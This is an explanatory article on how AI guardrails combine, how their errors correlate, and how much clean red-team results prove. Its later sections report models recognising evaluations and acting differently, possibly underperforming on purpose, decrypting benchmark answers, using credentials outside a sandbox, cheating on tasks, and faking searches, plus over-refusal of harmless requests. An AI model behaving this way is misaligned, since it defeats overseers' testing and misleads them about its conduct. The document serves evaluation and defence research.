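Operators use several guardrails because they expect one to catch what another misses. How well this works depends on how the system combines their results and how often they fail on the same messages.

### The error rates of a pair

Suppose two guardrails each miss 10% of harmful messages and flag 1% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. If either guardrail can block a message on its own, a harmful message gets through only when both miss it, which happens 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. A harmless message gets through only when neither flags it, so the pair flags 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99% of harmless messages.

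Some systems, such as a simple cascade, block a message only when both guardrails flag it. The miss rate then rises to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%, and the false positive rate falls to 1% × 1% = 0.01%.

These figures change if the guardrails tend to fail on the same messages. To see by how much, record a 1 each time a guardrail misses a harmful message and a 0 each time it catches one. If both guardrails have the miss rate *m*, each set of records has an average of *m* and a variance of *m*(1 − *m*). The covariance, which measures how much more often the misses coincide than chance would predict, is the joint miss rate minus *m*². Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation *r*, so:

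joint miss rate = *m*² + *r* · *m*(1 − *m*)

If *m* is 10%, the joint miss rate is 1% when *r* is 0, 5.5% when *r* is 0.5, and 10% when *r* is 1. When *r* is 1, the second guardrail catches nothing that the first one misses.

An operator can measure the correlation *r* between two guardrails' misses by running both on the same harmful messages. If each misses 100 out of 1,000 and 55 get past both, *r* is 0.5. Adding the second guardrail stops 45 messages that the first misses.

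A moderate correlation can mean that one guardrail is completely redundant. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for content moderation models, reports average miss rates of 10.9% for the classifier WildGuard and 34.5% for Llama Guard 3. With rates that far apart, the correlation between their misses cannot exceed 0.48, and at that value Llama Guard would catch nothing that WildGuard missed. The joint miss rate, the share of cases that both guardrails miss, is therefore easier to interpret than the correlation.

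### The cost of extra protection

The same formula works for false positives. The table below applies it to a service that receives a million messages, of which one in 10,000 is harmful. Where *r* is 0.5, that value applies to both kinds of error.

| Arrangement | Harmful messages caught, out of 100 | Harmless messages flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guardrail | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
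| Either can block, unrelated errors | 99 | 19,898 | 0.5% |
| Either can block, *r* = 0.5 | 94.5 | 14,949 | 0.6% |
| Both must flag, unrelated errors | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Both must flag, *r* = 0.5 | 85.5 | 5,049 | 1.7% |

When either guardrail can block a message on its own and their errors are unrelated, fewer than 1 flag in 200 is correct. Adding the second guardrail catches 9 more harmful messages and blocks 9,899 more harmless ones, or about 1,100 for each extra catch. If *r* is 0.5 for both kinds of error, the extra catches and the extra harmless blocks both fall by half, so the ratio stays the same. If *r* is 0.5 for missed harmful messages but the false alarms are unrelated, the ratio doubles to about 2,200 harmless messages blocked for each extra catch.

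An operator that lets either guardrail block should therefore look for two that miss different harmful messages but wrongly flag the same harmless ones. In a cascade, the second check is useful when its false alarms are unrelated to the first's. If both checks tend to react to the same innocent phrases, the share of flags that are correct drops from 45% to 1.7%.

The operator could have made the first guardrail stricter instead of adding another. The pair with *r* = 0.5 misses 5.5% of harmful messages and flags about 1.5% of harmless ones. If lowering the first guardrail's threshold until it flags the same share of harmless messages would cut its misses to 5%, the single guardrail is better and costs less to run. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) found that, at the same false positive rate, monitors that read a model's internal activations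 did no better than the model's own behaviour. A study that reports fewer misses after adding a layer can't show that the layer was worth adding unless it holds the false positive rate constant.

### Why guardrails fail together

Correlation between failures matters more as the number of layers grows. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten layers of protection that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together in one case in ten billion. If they all fail in exactly the same cases, the failure rate is still 10%.

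Dung and Mai examined whether seven conditions might defeat each of seven techniques for making AI systems safe. Three techniques that fit easily into current training methods, including training on human ratings of a model's replies, might all fail under the same five conditions. The techniques are ways of building and training models, not guardrails. Dung and Mai reached their conclusions by argument, without testing any systems, and describe the analysis as exploratory.

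The advice to favour protections that fail in different circumstances applies to guardrails too. Suppose an operator already has a guardrail that misses 10% of harmful messages. If the operator adds another that also misses 10%, and the two guardrails' errors have a correlation of 0.5, then 5.5% of harmful messages get past both. If the second guardrail instead misses 20% but its errors are unrelated to the first's, 2% get past both.

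Guardrails can fail together for several reasons. Two classifiers trained on the same examples may both miss a kind of threat that the examples left out, and two built on the same language model may both misread a dialect or fail to recognise a threat framed as fiction. Some messages are also hard to judge. Suppose 80% of harmful messages are plain and each guardrail misses 1% of them, while the other 20% are disguised and each guardrail misses 46%. Each guardrail misses about 10% overall. Even if their errors are unrelated within each group, both miss about 4.2% of harmful messages, more than four times the 1% expected if their errors were unrelated across all harmful messages.

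General-purpose language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they often chose the same answer. More accurate models agreed more often in this way, as did models with a common origin, as one would expect. But a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. This is indirect evidence about guardrails. A guardrail that can answer only "safe" or "unsafe" has one possible wrong answer for each message, so two of them always agree when both are wrong. The relevant measure for guardrails is how often both are wrong about the same message.

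*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured this more directly, by testing whether pairs of jailbreak defences were vulnerable on the same harmful behaviours. The highest correlation was 0.646, between two probes that read the same network at different depths and were trained on the same pool of examples. If each probe missed 10% of attacks, that correlation would mean that both missed 6.8%. However, the correlation was only 0.026 above the study's baseline, so the probes' common design may explain little of the overlap. One of the probes was also better at distinguishing two collections of harmless text than at detecting harm, which suggests that some of the correlation came from the choice of test material.

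Guardrails can share false alarms as well. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors* describes a user who asked for synonyms for "happy" to "murder" in an essay. The chat model Gemma-3-12B refused this harmless request, and a monitor that read the model's activations just before its reply also flagged it. Llama-3-8B answered the request, and a reading of its activations at the same position did not flag it. Such a monitor partly reflects whether the model itself treats a request as harmful, so operators should not count its agreement with a refusal as independent confirmation.

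Different models also appear to fail on different prompts. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) examined 41,944 prompt-reply pairs from seven downloadable models. At least one model gave a harmful reply to 8.5% of the prompts, but all seven did so for only 3.5% of those. A second model might therefore catch many of the first one's failures. The prompts were single messages, though, and the largest model had 27 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for longer conversations or the most capable models.

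With three or more guardrails, an operator can also block by majority vote. If three guardrails each miss 10% of harmful messages and their errors are unrelated, the vote would miss 2.8%, since a message gets through only if at least two guardrails miss it. Related errors can remove this advantage. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions, and those that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the 15 answers alone don't show which one to trust. An operator that lets any single guardrail block a message will stop harmful messages that only one guardrail detects, but will also block harmless messages that only one flags by mistake.

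### What comparisons of single guardrails can show

The 2025 survey of jailbreak guardrails also tested 13 configurations against nine types of jailbreak. Some guardrails appeared twice, once reading only the user's message and once reading the model's reply as well. The survey measured safety by the attack success rate and by the share of attacks that passed the guardrail, whether or not the model then complied. It also measured the added delay, the extra memory and the false positive rate on harmless prompts.

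They converted each of the five results to a scale from 0 for the worst guardrail to 1 for the best and averaged them. PromptGuard, a small classifier that uses almost no memory, came first with an average of 0.83, even though it let a relatively large share of attacks through. GuardReasoner, which reasons at length before giving a verdict, came eleventh when it read the reply as well as the message, because it was the slowest and used the most memory. Without delay and memory in the average, GuardReasoner comes first, with 0.96 against PromptGuard's 0.72. A company with spare computing power might reasonably prefer it.

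The survey ranks guardrails individually and doesn't report results for combinations. Two top-ranked guardrails might miss the same attacks, and a low-ranked one might catch them.

*Safety-Flag* compared four specialised models with general-purpose language models on the same items, averaged over several benchmarks:

| Model | False positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion parameters | 3.8% | 50.2% |
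| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard, 7 billion | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Aegis, 7 billion | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| General-purpose models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% |

If the errors of Llama Guard and WildGuard were independent, blocking every item that either one flags would miss 3.8% of harmful items and block 17.3% of harmless ones. Few public services could accept that many false positives on ordinary traffic, although benchmark items are usually harder to judge than everyday messages.

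Such figures may not hold on another benchmark. *TRACE* (2026), which tested 18 guardrail models on prompts, reasoning and final replies, reported that the ShieldGemma models had much higher false positive rates than miss rates, the reverse of the result in *Safety-Flag*. The two benchmarks may have used different thresholds, or one may have included harmless messages that are easier to mistake for harmful ones. One may also have counted a safe verdict as the positive result, which would swap the two rates. Operators can't predict from either paper how ShieldGemma will behave on their own traffic. *TRACE* also found that the same form of disguise reduced accuracy most at all three stages, so checking both the prompt and the reply may not make up for that weakness.

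### Removing one layer at a time

Researchers can measure what a guardrail adds to a system by switching it off and repeating the test. Very few published studies isolate what rules add to classifiers, and the most detailed one from 2026 concerns AI agents rather than chat. In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) ran this kind of test on BARBICAN, a gateway that their own research group built to protect agents against prompt injection. In these attacks, text in a web page or file carries instructions meant to take over an agent. The gateway combines hand-written rules with a comparison against known types of attack, and a small classifier judges borderline cases.

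Five of the rules send certain suspicious messages for further checks. On 25,000 test prompts, half of them attacks, the full gateway caught 80.67% of attacks, compared with 73.18% without these rules. The false positive rate hardly changed (4.16% with the rules, 4.02% without). But the rules target patterns from the group's own prompt generator, which produced about four fifths of the test prompts. The test therefore shows that rules can help against patterns their authors know about, which isn't what operators most need to know.

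The whole gateway did much worse on 2,003 records from other collections. Prompt Guard 2, a public classifier, did better on its own:

| System | Attacks caught | Harmless records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Whole gateway | 31.2% | 18.0% |
| Gateway with Prompt Guard 2 in an early stage | 45.4% | 17.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 alone | 78.2% | 16.9% |

The layered system lost much of the better classifier's ability because its other parts also influenced the final decision. Anyone who proposes a layered system should report how its best component performs alone.

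How common attacks are can also affect whether a layer is worth having. BARBICAN compares messages with 118 stored patterns. In a test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, switching this memory off lost 258 correct detections and removed 206 false positives, so the memory made the system slightly more accurate on that test. At the same rates, in a million messages with 100 attacks, the memory would catch about two more attacks and add about 16,500 false positives.

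A guardrail's measured contribution can depend even more on how researchers switch it off. BARBICAN sent 7,453 borderline prompts to its small classifier, and 97% of them were attacks. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş removed the classifier in three ways, and a researcher could honestly report any of the resulting figures as its contribution. Letting the prompts continue as if allowed changed 674 decisions across the system. Leaving them unresolved, so that the system blocked most of them by default, changed 135. Following the gateway's own procedure for an unavailable classifier changed 12.

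They then kept the classifier's step in the system but replaced its answers with a constant verdict. The classifier's answers had determined only 152 decisions, all about attacks. Always answering "malicious" caught 12 more attacks than the real classifier and caused no extra false positives, because the rest of the system blocked every harmless prompt that reached this stage, whatever the classifier answered. In a sample of 19 layered defences, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found 16 that had been tested by removing or isolating components to measure their contribution, and none that had been checked with a constant verdict.

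A second classifier can still be useful. The same researchers simulated a cascade in which Prompt Guard 2 sent borderline prompts to Llama Guard 3. On the 25,000 prompts, the cascade caught 91.0% of attacks and flagged 11.9% of harmless prompts. When the researchers fixed Llama Guard 3's answer at "malicious", the cascade flagged 20.9% of harmless prompts and caught barely more attacks. When they fixed it at "harmless", the cascade caught only 86.0% of attacks. Llama Guard 3's own answers therefore improved the result on these prompts, but on the independent records they were little better than chance for borderline cases.

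Removing layers one at a time can also make useful guardrails look useless. If two guardrails catch the same attacks, removing either one alone changes nothing. Researchers have to remove both to see that the system needs at least one. *NRT-Bench* (2026), a test of AI operators in simulated control rooms, allows such experiments because researchers can switch most of its ten optional protective layers on and off independently. These layers include fixed rules, such as a limit on messages from each sender.

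### Attackers who adapt

The joint miss rate on a fixed set of messages measures protection against attackers who don't respond to the defence. In 2025 researchers found that most of twelve published defences failed once attackers adapted to them. An attacker who can keep trying looks for messages that every layer misses, even if they are rare in the test set. If two guardrails jointly miss 1% of attempts and attempts are independent, an attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

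Testers therefore need to attack the complete system. Attacking each layer separately may show that two layers are weak on the same subject, but a message that defeats one may not defeat the other. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* distinguishes being weak on the same subject from being defeated by the same prompt, and tests each safeguard on the prompts produced by attacks on the others. This still doesn't fully reproduce an attacker who searches for a prompt that defeats all the safeguards at once.

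Layering also does little when every layer is weak. In the 2025 survey, the most adaptive method succeeded more than 90% of the time against most guardrails. If two guardrails each let 90% of such attacks through and their errors were independent, the pair would still let 81% through.

### Over-refusal as a cost

Measured rates of over-refusal depend heavily on which harmless messages the tester chooses. In the 2025 survey, the highest false positive rate on everyday requests, such as those in AlpacaEval, was 8.3%. On OR-Bench, which uses harmless prompts that look dangerous, one guardrail flagged 22.1%. Anthropic's 2026 cascade flagged 0.05% of real traffic, but its classifiers cover a narrow range of severe harms, and most real messages are far outside that range. These three figures therefore can't be used to rank the guardrails. An operator needs both a sample of its own traffic, to learn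 how often users meet a false block, and a set of alarming but harmless prompts, to learn which kinds of harmless request are blocked.

A filter's false positives don't always deprive the user of a useful answer. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety* found that at least 93% of replies to prompts labelled malicious were safe, so a filter that rejects every such prompt mostly blocks safe exchanges. Some of those safe replies were probably refusals, and the user would have lost little if they had been blocked. Others may have answered the legitimate part of a badly worded question.

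Checking the reply as well as the message can help separate these cases. In the 2025 survey, WildGuard flagged more than 10% of the OR-Bench prompts when it read only the message, and less than 5% when it also read the reply. But the user waits longer, and the operator pays for a reply that it may never show.

An average false positive rate also hides who gets blocked. Suppose 2% of messages come from people who work with dangerous subjects, such as nurses, security engineers and biology students. If the system blocks 40% of their harmless questions and 0.2% of everyone else's, the overall rate is about 1%. Anthropic concentrated wrongful blocks in this way when it launched Claude Fable 5 and blocked nearly all biology questions. Frequent users also get blocked more often. At a false positive rate of 1.99%, someone who sends 50 harmless messages in a week has a 63% chance of at least one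 wrongful block, if the errors are independent.

People disagree about how often filters can acceptably block legitimate requests. Supporters of strict filters point out that a blocked user can usually rephrase the question or look elsewhere, while nobody can take back working instructions for a weapon. Opponents answer that determined attackers also rephrase and look elsewhere, often more patiently than legitimate users. Refusals can also do harm, especially in a crisis, and companies can easily overlook them because a user who gives up may never complain, whereas a harmful answer can end up in the news.

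Much of this disagreement is about how many wrongful blocks are worth accepting to prevent one harmful answer. In the example of a million messages, adding the second guardrail causes about 1,100 extra wrongful blocks for each extra harmful message it catches. Many people would accept that to prevent help with a nerve agent, but few would to prevent an insult. If only one message in a million is harmful, the number rises to about 110,000, so even preventing a serious harm may not justify applying the guardrail to all traffic.

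The operator can reduce wrongful blocks by sending only some messages to the second guardrail. If a subject filter selects 1% of the original million messages, including all 100 harmful ones, the number of wrongful blocks per extra harmful message caught falls from 1,100 to about 11, provided the guardrail's false positive rate stays at 1%. That assumption is optimistic, because harmless questions about a dangerous subject are harder to tell from harmful ones. The remaining wrongful blocks would also all affect people who ask about that subject.

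## Working out how much a clean test result proves

Developers often report that a test found no harmful output. This null result can come from a safe system or from an unsafe one that fails too rarely for the test to catch. It is stronger evidence of safety when the developer ran many independent tests that closely resembled real use.

### The chance of passing by luck

Suppose a system gives a harmful reply to a share *p* of messages. It passes one test with probability 1 − *p*. If the tests are independent, it passes *n* of them in a row with probability:

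(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A system that fails once in 100 messages therefore has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests.

A tester who has just seen *n* clean results wants to know how high *p* could still be. By convention, statisticians look for the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

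*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. If the true harm rate were above 3/*n*, the test would have found at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The probability that the rate is below 3/*n* also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test, so it is not necessarily 95%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this to public safety benchmarks. One of them, AdvBench, has 520 harmful requests. If a system gives no harmful replies to them, the upper limit on its harm rate is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. The table gives Kaur's figures for several true harm rates, with the number of failures each would cause in 1.2 billion conversations.

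| True harm rate | Chance of passing all 520 prompts | Prompts needed to keep that chance below 5% | Failures in 1.2 billion conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 | 12 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 | 1.2 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 | 120,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 | 12,000 |

If a service had 1.2 billion weekly users who each held one conversation, and 1 conversation in 100,000 went wrong, it would have 12,000 failures a week. It would still almost always pass a test of 520 prompts.

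The paper is a preprint by one author at a security company, and its harm rates are assumed rather than measured on particular models. But the mathematics is standard, and anyone can check the table with a calculator. Kaur traces the rule of three to a 1983 paper on medical statistics.

Small tests can still provide strong evidence about common failures. Suppose a system's harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%. A clean run of 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean run is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate.

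How much evidence a developer needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose releasing the worse of two such systems would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and before testing the developer thinks it is equally likely to have either one. To justify release, a clean run must then be 100 times as likely from the safer system as from the worse one. Kaur calculates that this takes 915 prompts if the worse system's rate is 1 in 100 and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

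Comparing two models' harm rates takes more prompts than putting an upper limit on one model's rate. This matters to developers whose pass rule requires a new model to do no worse than the old one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each model. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is about 23%.

### Why real tests prove less than their size suggests

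The formula assumes independent tests, but testers often produce prompts by rewording a smaller number of requests. A system that refuses one version will probably refuse the others too, so each extra version adds little information. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of prompts in each family of similar requests, and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a family. If 520 prompts come in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is 520/1.9, or about 274, and the rule of three gives a limit of about 1.1% instead of 0.57%. With families of 25, the limit rises to about 2%. These limits are approximate, and Kaur recommends modeling the clustering statistically for formal reports.

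Repeated replies to the same prompt cause a similar problem. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 stated that 4 of 328 test prompts produced a reply more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. A reader can estimate the share of prompts that could cause a failure (1.2%, with a 95% range from 0.33% to 3.09%), but not the share of replies that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

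Test prompts also differ from real messages. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 messages that users had sent to chat models. On a measure of shared wording, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against each other but only 0.057 against the users' messages. A measure of similar meaning gave almost the same gap. The gap is unsurprising because the benchmarks imitate attackers and most users aren't attackers. The benchmark prompts may resemble real attacks quite well, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

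A system that refuses every request for a bomb recipe may still give dangerous advice about alcohol and painkillers. More bomb requests wouldn't reveal this, so a clean result, however large the test, is evidence only about the kinds of harm its prompts cover.

### Models that recognise a test

A test also proves less if the model can tell that it is a test and behaves differently. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked it to separate tests from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The tests were often recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py".

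There are signs that models both recognise tests when asked and act on that recognition. Fortune (2025) reported in October that Apollo Research had tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and could not rule out that its low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness". Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a more blatant case on BrowseComp, which tests how well a model finds obscure information on the web. In some runs, Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

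Anthropic conceded in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that the company also thought a model might deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities. Anthropic is making its tests more realistic by building them from records of real internal use, but it also wants evidence that doesn't depend on realistic tests, such as monitoring after release.

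The problem grew with Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model that Anthropic released in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both flagged suspected tests more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic said this made their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

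Anthropic also looked for awareness of being tested that the model did not express. In the company's automated audits, an investigator examined the model's internal activity, and a judge model scored how much this awareness had shaped the tested model's behavior. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that awareness influenced a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the system card includes little about how the model's choices changed. Without the direction and size of the change, readers don't know how to correct the other results.

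Greater awareness does not necessarily explain a better score. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. The newer model's suspicion may not account for this difference, because Opus 5.5 used them in only 3.3% of scenarios, although its awareness score in the audits was almost the same as Mythos 5.1's. The audits and the sandbox scenarios are different tests, so this comparison is only suggestive.

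A direct way to measure the effect is to run the same task with and without a sign that it is a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this with a task that tempts a model to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, used only one task for this comparison and calls the results very tentative. Such measurements are expensive, which is why peralice tried only one change to the prompt. A developer with a larger budget could repeat the comparison on many tasks, and a large gap would be a good reason to distrust a clean result.

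### Why attack success rates often cannot be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that differences in attack success rate often don't support the conclusion that one system is safer than another. Comparing a rate of 5% for one system with 20% for another is valid only if both figures estimate the same quantity and measure it accurately.

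Studies often count attempts differently. Suppose a tester sends two systems the same set of harmful requests. System A always complies with 10% of them and always refuses the rest. System B might comply with any of them, but does so only 2% of the time. The ranking depends on the scoring rule:

| Scoring rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests that succeed on a single attempt | 10% | 2% |
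| Share of requests that succeed at least once in 50 attempts | 10% | 64% |

System B's second figure is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰. System A looks five times as vulnerable as System B on a single attempt, but System B looks more than six times as vulnerable as System A over 50 attempts. Both rules are reasonable, since a single attempt is closer to the experience of someone who asks once and 50 attempts are closer to what a persistent attacker can achieve.

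Chouldechova and her co-authors found this mismatch in published work. One study reported that its new attack succeeded on 89% of requests, compared with 31% for an established attack. But the new attack generated 392 replies to each request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising, while the established one generated a single reply. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 replies will be harmful.

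They then sent harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to a small Llama 2 model and sampled 50 replies to each at a setting that makes replies more random. At least one reply was judged harmful for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent power may have come from repeated attempts.

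The judge can also create a difference where none exists. If it recognises a share *t* of harmful replies and wrongly counts a share *f* of harmless ones as successes, a system with a true success rate *α* will on average get a reported rate of:

*tα* + *f*(1 − *α*)

Suppose two systems each give harmful replies 50% of the time. For the first system, the judge catches 76% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones, so the reported rate is 46%. For the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the reported rate is 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both systems, so publishing its overall accuracy would not reveal that its errors differ between them. Researchers have to check the judge separately on each system.

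Some requests labelled harmful in tests are not harmful. The earlier study's 160 requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova's team judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's rules for only one of the study's ten requests about political activities, so a system that answers the other nine may simply be useful.

These objections apply to comparisons, not to every use of red teaming. A single harmful reply still proves that the system can produce one, and the developer can fix the fault without knowing how common it is.

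### What a skilled attack can add

A skilled tester who adapts to the system's replies may reveal more than thousands of fixed prompts. The strength of the evidence depends on how well the tester's campaign, meaning one complete attempt to break the system, distinguishes safe systems from unsafe ones. In an example with invented figures, Kaur supposes that a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems but only 10% of safe ones. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely if the system is safe. Equally strong evidence would require about 4,400 fixed prompts with no harmful replies, if the unsafe system's harm rate were 1 in 1,000 and the safe one's half that.

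A high success rate alone doesn't make a failed campaign strong evidence of safety. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of safe systems, it is only 1.5 times as likely to fail against a safe system as against an unsafe one. Even five such failures would provide less evidence than one failure of the more selective campaign. The attack success rate doesn't distinguish the two campaigns because it measures only how often the attack works.

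Each campaign also counts as only one trial, even if the tester sends 100 messages, because each message is adapted to the last reply. Another trial needs a different tester who starts without knowing what the first one learned. Few developers can afford many such trials. After three clean campaigns, the chance that the next will succeed could still be as high as 63%, because three campaigns with that chance of success would all fail about 5% of the time (0.37³).

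A failed campaign may also mean that the tester wasn't good enough. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one.

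Testers can partly work out how much a clean result proves by running the same tests on a model known to have the weakness. Scientists call this a positive control. If the tests miss the weakness in that model, a clean result on the new model means little. Kaur found that developers often build such models but almost never report how often their tests find the weakness. Finding it in the control model is less reassuring if the new model recognises tests and the control model doesn't.

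### Estimating rare failures from smaller samples

A model that refuses a prompt once may give a harmful reply on the thousandth attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from Anthropic, uses the small probabilities of such replies to predict failures that a test is too small to show.

One study estimated the probability that a model would produce a particular harmful output in response to each prompt. This was usually calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, which takes much less computation than sampling thousands of replies. The study then measured how the probability for the riskiest prompt rises as the number of prompts grows. For many kinds of harm, the negative logarithm of this probability shrinks by a roughly constant factor each time the number of prompts increases tenfold. Testers can measure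 that factor on a small set of prompts and extend the trend to larger sets.

The following example uses invented figures. The first two rows are measurements, and the factor between them is 3/4, so the forecast multiplies by 3/4 again for each further row:

| Number of prompts | Logarithm (base 10) of the riskiest prompt's probability | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
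| 1,000 | −3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.25 | 1 in 178 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.69 | 1 in 49 |

A tester who sent each of the first 1,000 prompts once would probably see no harm. But the forecast is that 100,000 prompts would likely include one that works about once in every 49 attempts.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts about dangerous chemicals and biological substances to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts of the riskiest prompt's probability were that close, and 34% were too low. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since the true value behind a forecast of 1 in 1,000 could be anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. Even so, such a forecast is far more informative than a report that no harmful outputs were observed.

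The method extrapolates to more prompts of the same kind, so it cannot predict what happens when attackers invent new kinds. Jones's team did not test it against attackers who adapt, or on real messages that differ from the test set. They checked forecasts only up to 1,000 times the sample size, and a service with a billion users would need to extrapolate much further. The models were Claude 3.5 and earlier, so the trend would need to be checked again on their successors.

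### Replaying past conversations through a new model

Test prompts differ from real messages, so Williams and colleagues test new models on real ones. They take a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model writes the next reply. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, and other models count the known kinds. After release, the researchers repeat the count on real traffic to see how accurate the first count was as a forecast.

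They tried this on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted the direction in 84% of cases. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts covers only disallowed content. For that category, replay was right in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. Models rarely took the replayed conversations for tests, and all three measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real use.

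For GPT-5.4, replay's forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They were better mainly where rates had changed substantially, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. Replay's worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, or 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the software used for replay and the software that runs ChatGPT.

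The method also misses very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has a 90% chance of not appearing in a sample of one million, yet 1.2 billion conversations would contain about 120 such failures. Old conversations can't show what people will ask of a model with new abilities. Each replay stops after one reply, and the sample leaves out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. OpenAI considers targeted tests better for rare but severe harms.

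Outside evaluators rarely have access to a company's conversations, so Williams's team repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to publish. On average, the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4, compared with about 1.8 for recent private data. That is accurate enough for an outsider to check roughly which failures are common, at least for OpenAI's models. WildChat may work less well for other companies' models because it consists of ChatGPT conversations.

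### What a report should state

In the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic says it has "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak". It doesn't give the number of attempts alongside that statement, so a reader of the summary cannot tell whether the search was long enough to find one. Williams and colleagues were more precise about GPT-5.4. They set a detection limit of about 0.003% in advance and reported that their audit had found no new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic. A behaviour just below this limit could still occur about 36,000 times in 1.2 billion conversations. The claim also depends on whether the audit can recognise new misbehaviour, and the only evidence that it can is that it would have caught calculator hacking.

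Kaur proposes a standard form for reporting null results. Together with the points that Chouldechova's team makes about scoring, it suggests that a report should state:

- the kind of harm, and the sort of user or attacker that the test represents
- what counts as one trial (a prompt, a conversation or a campaign), with the exact numbers of trials and failures
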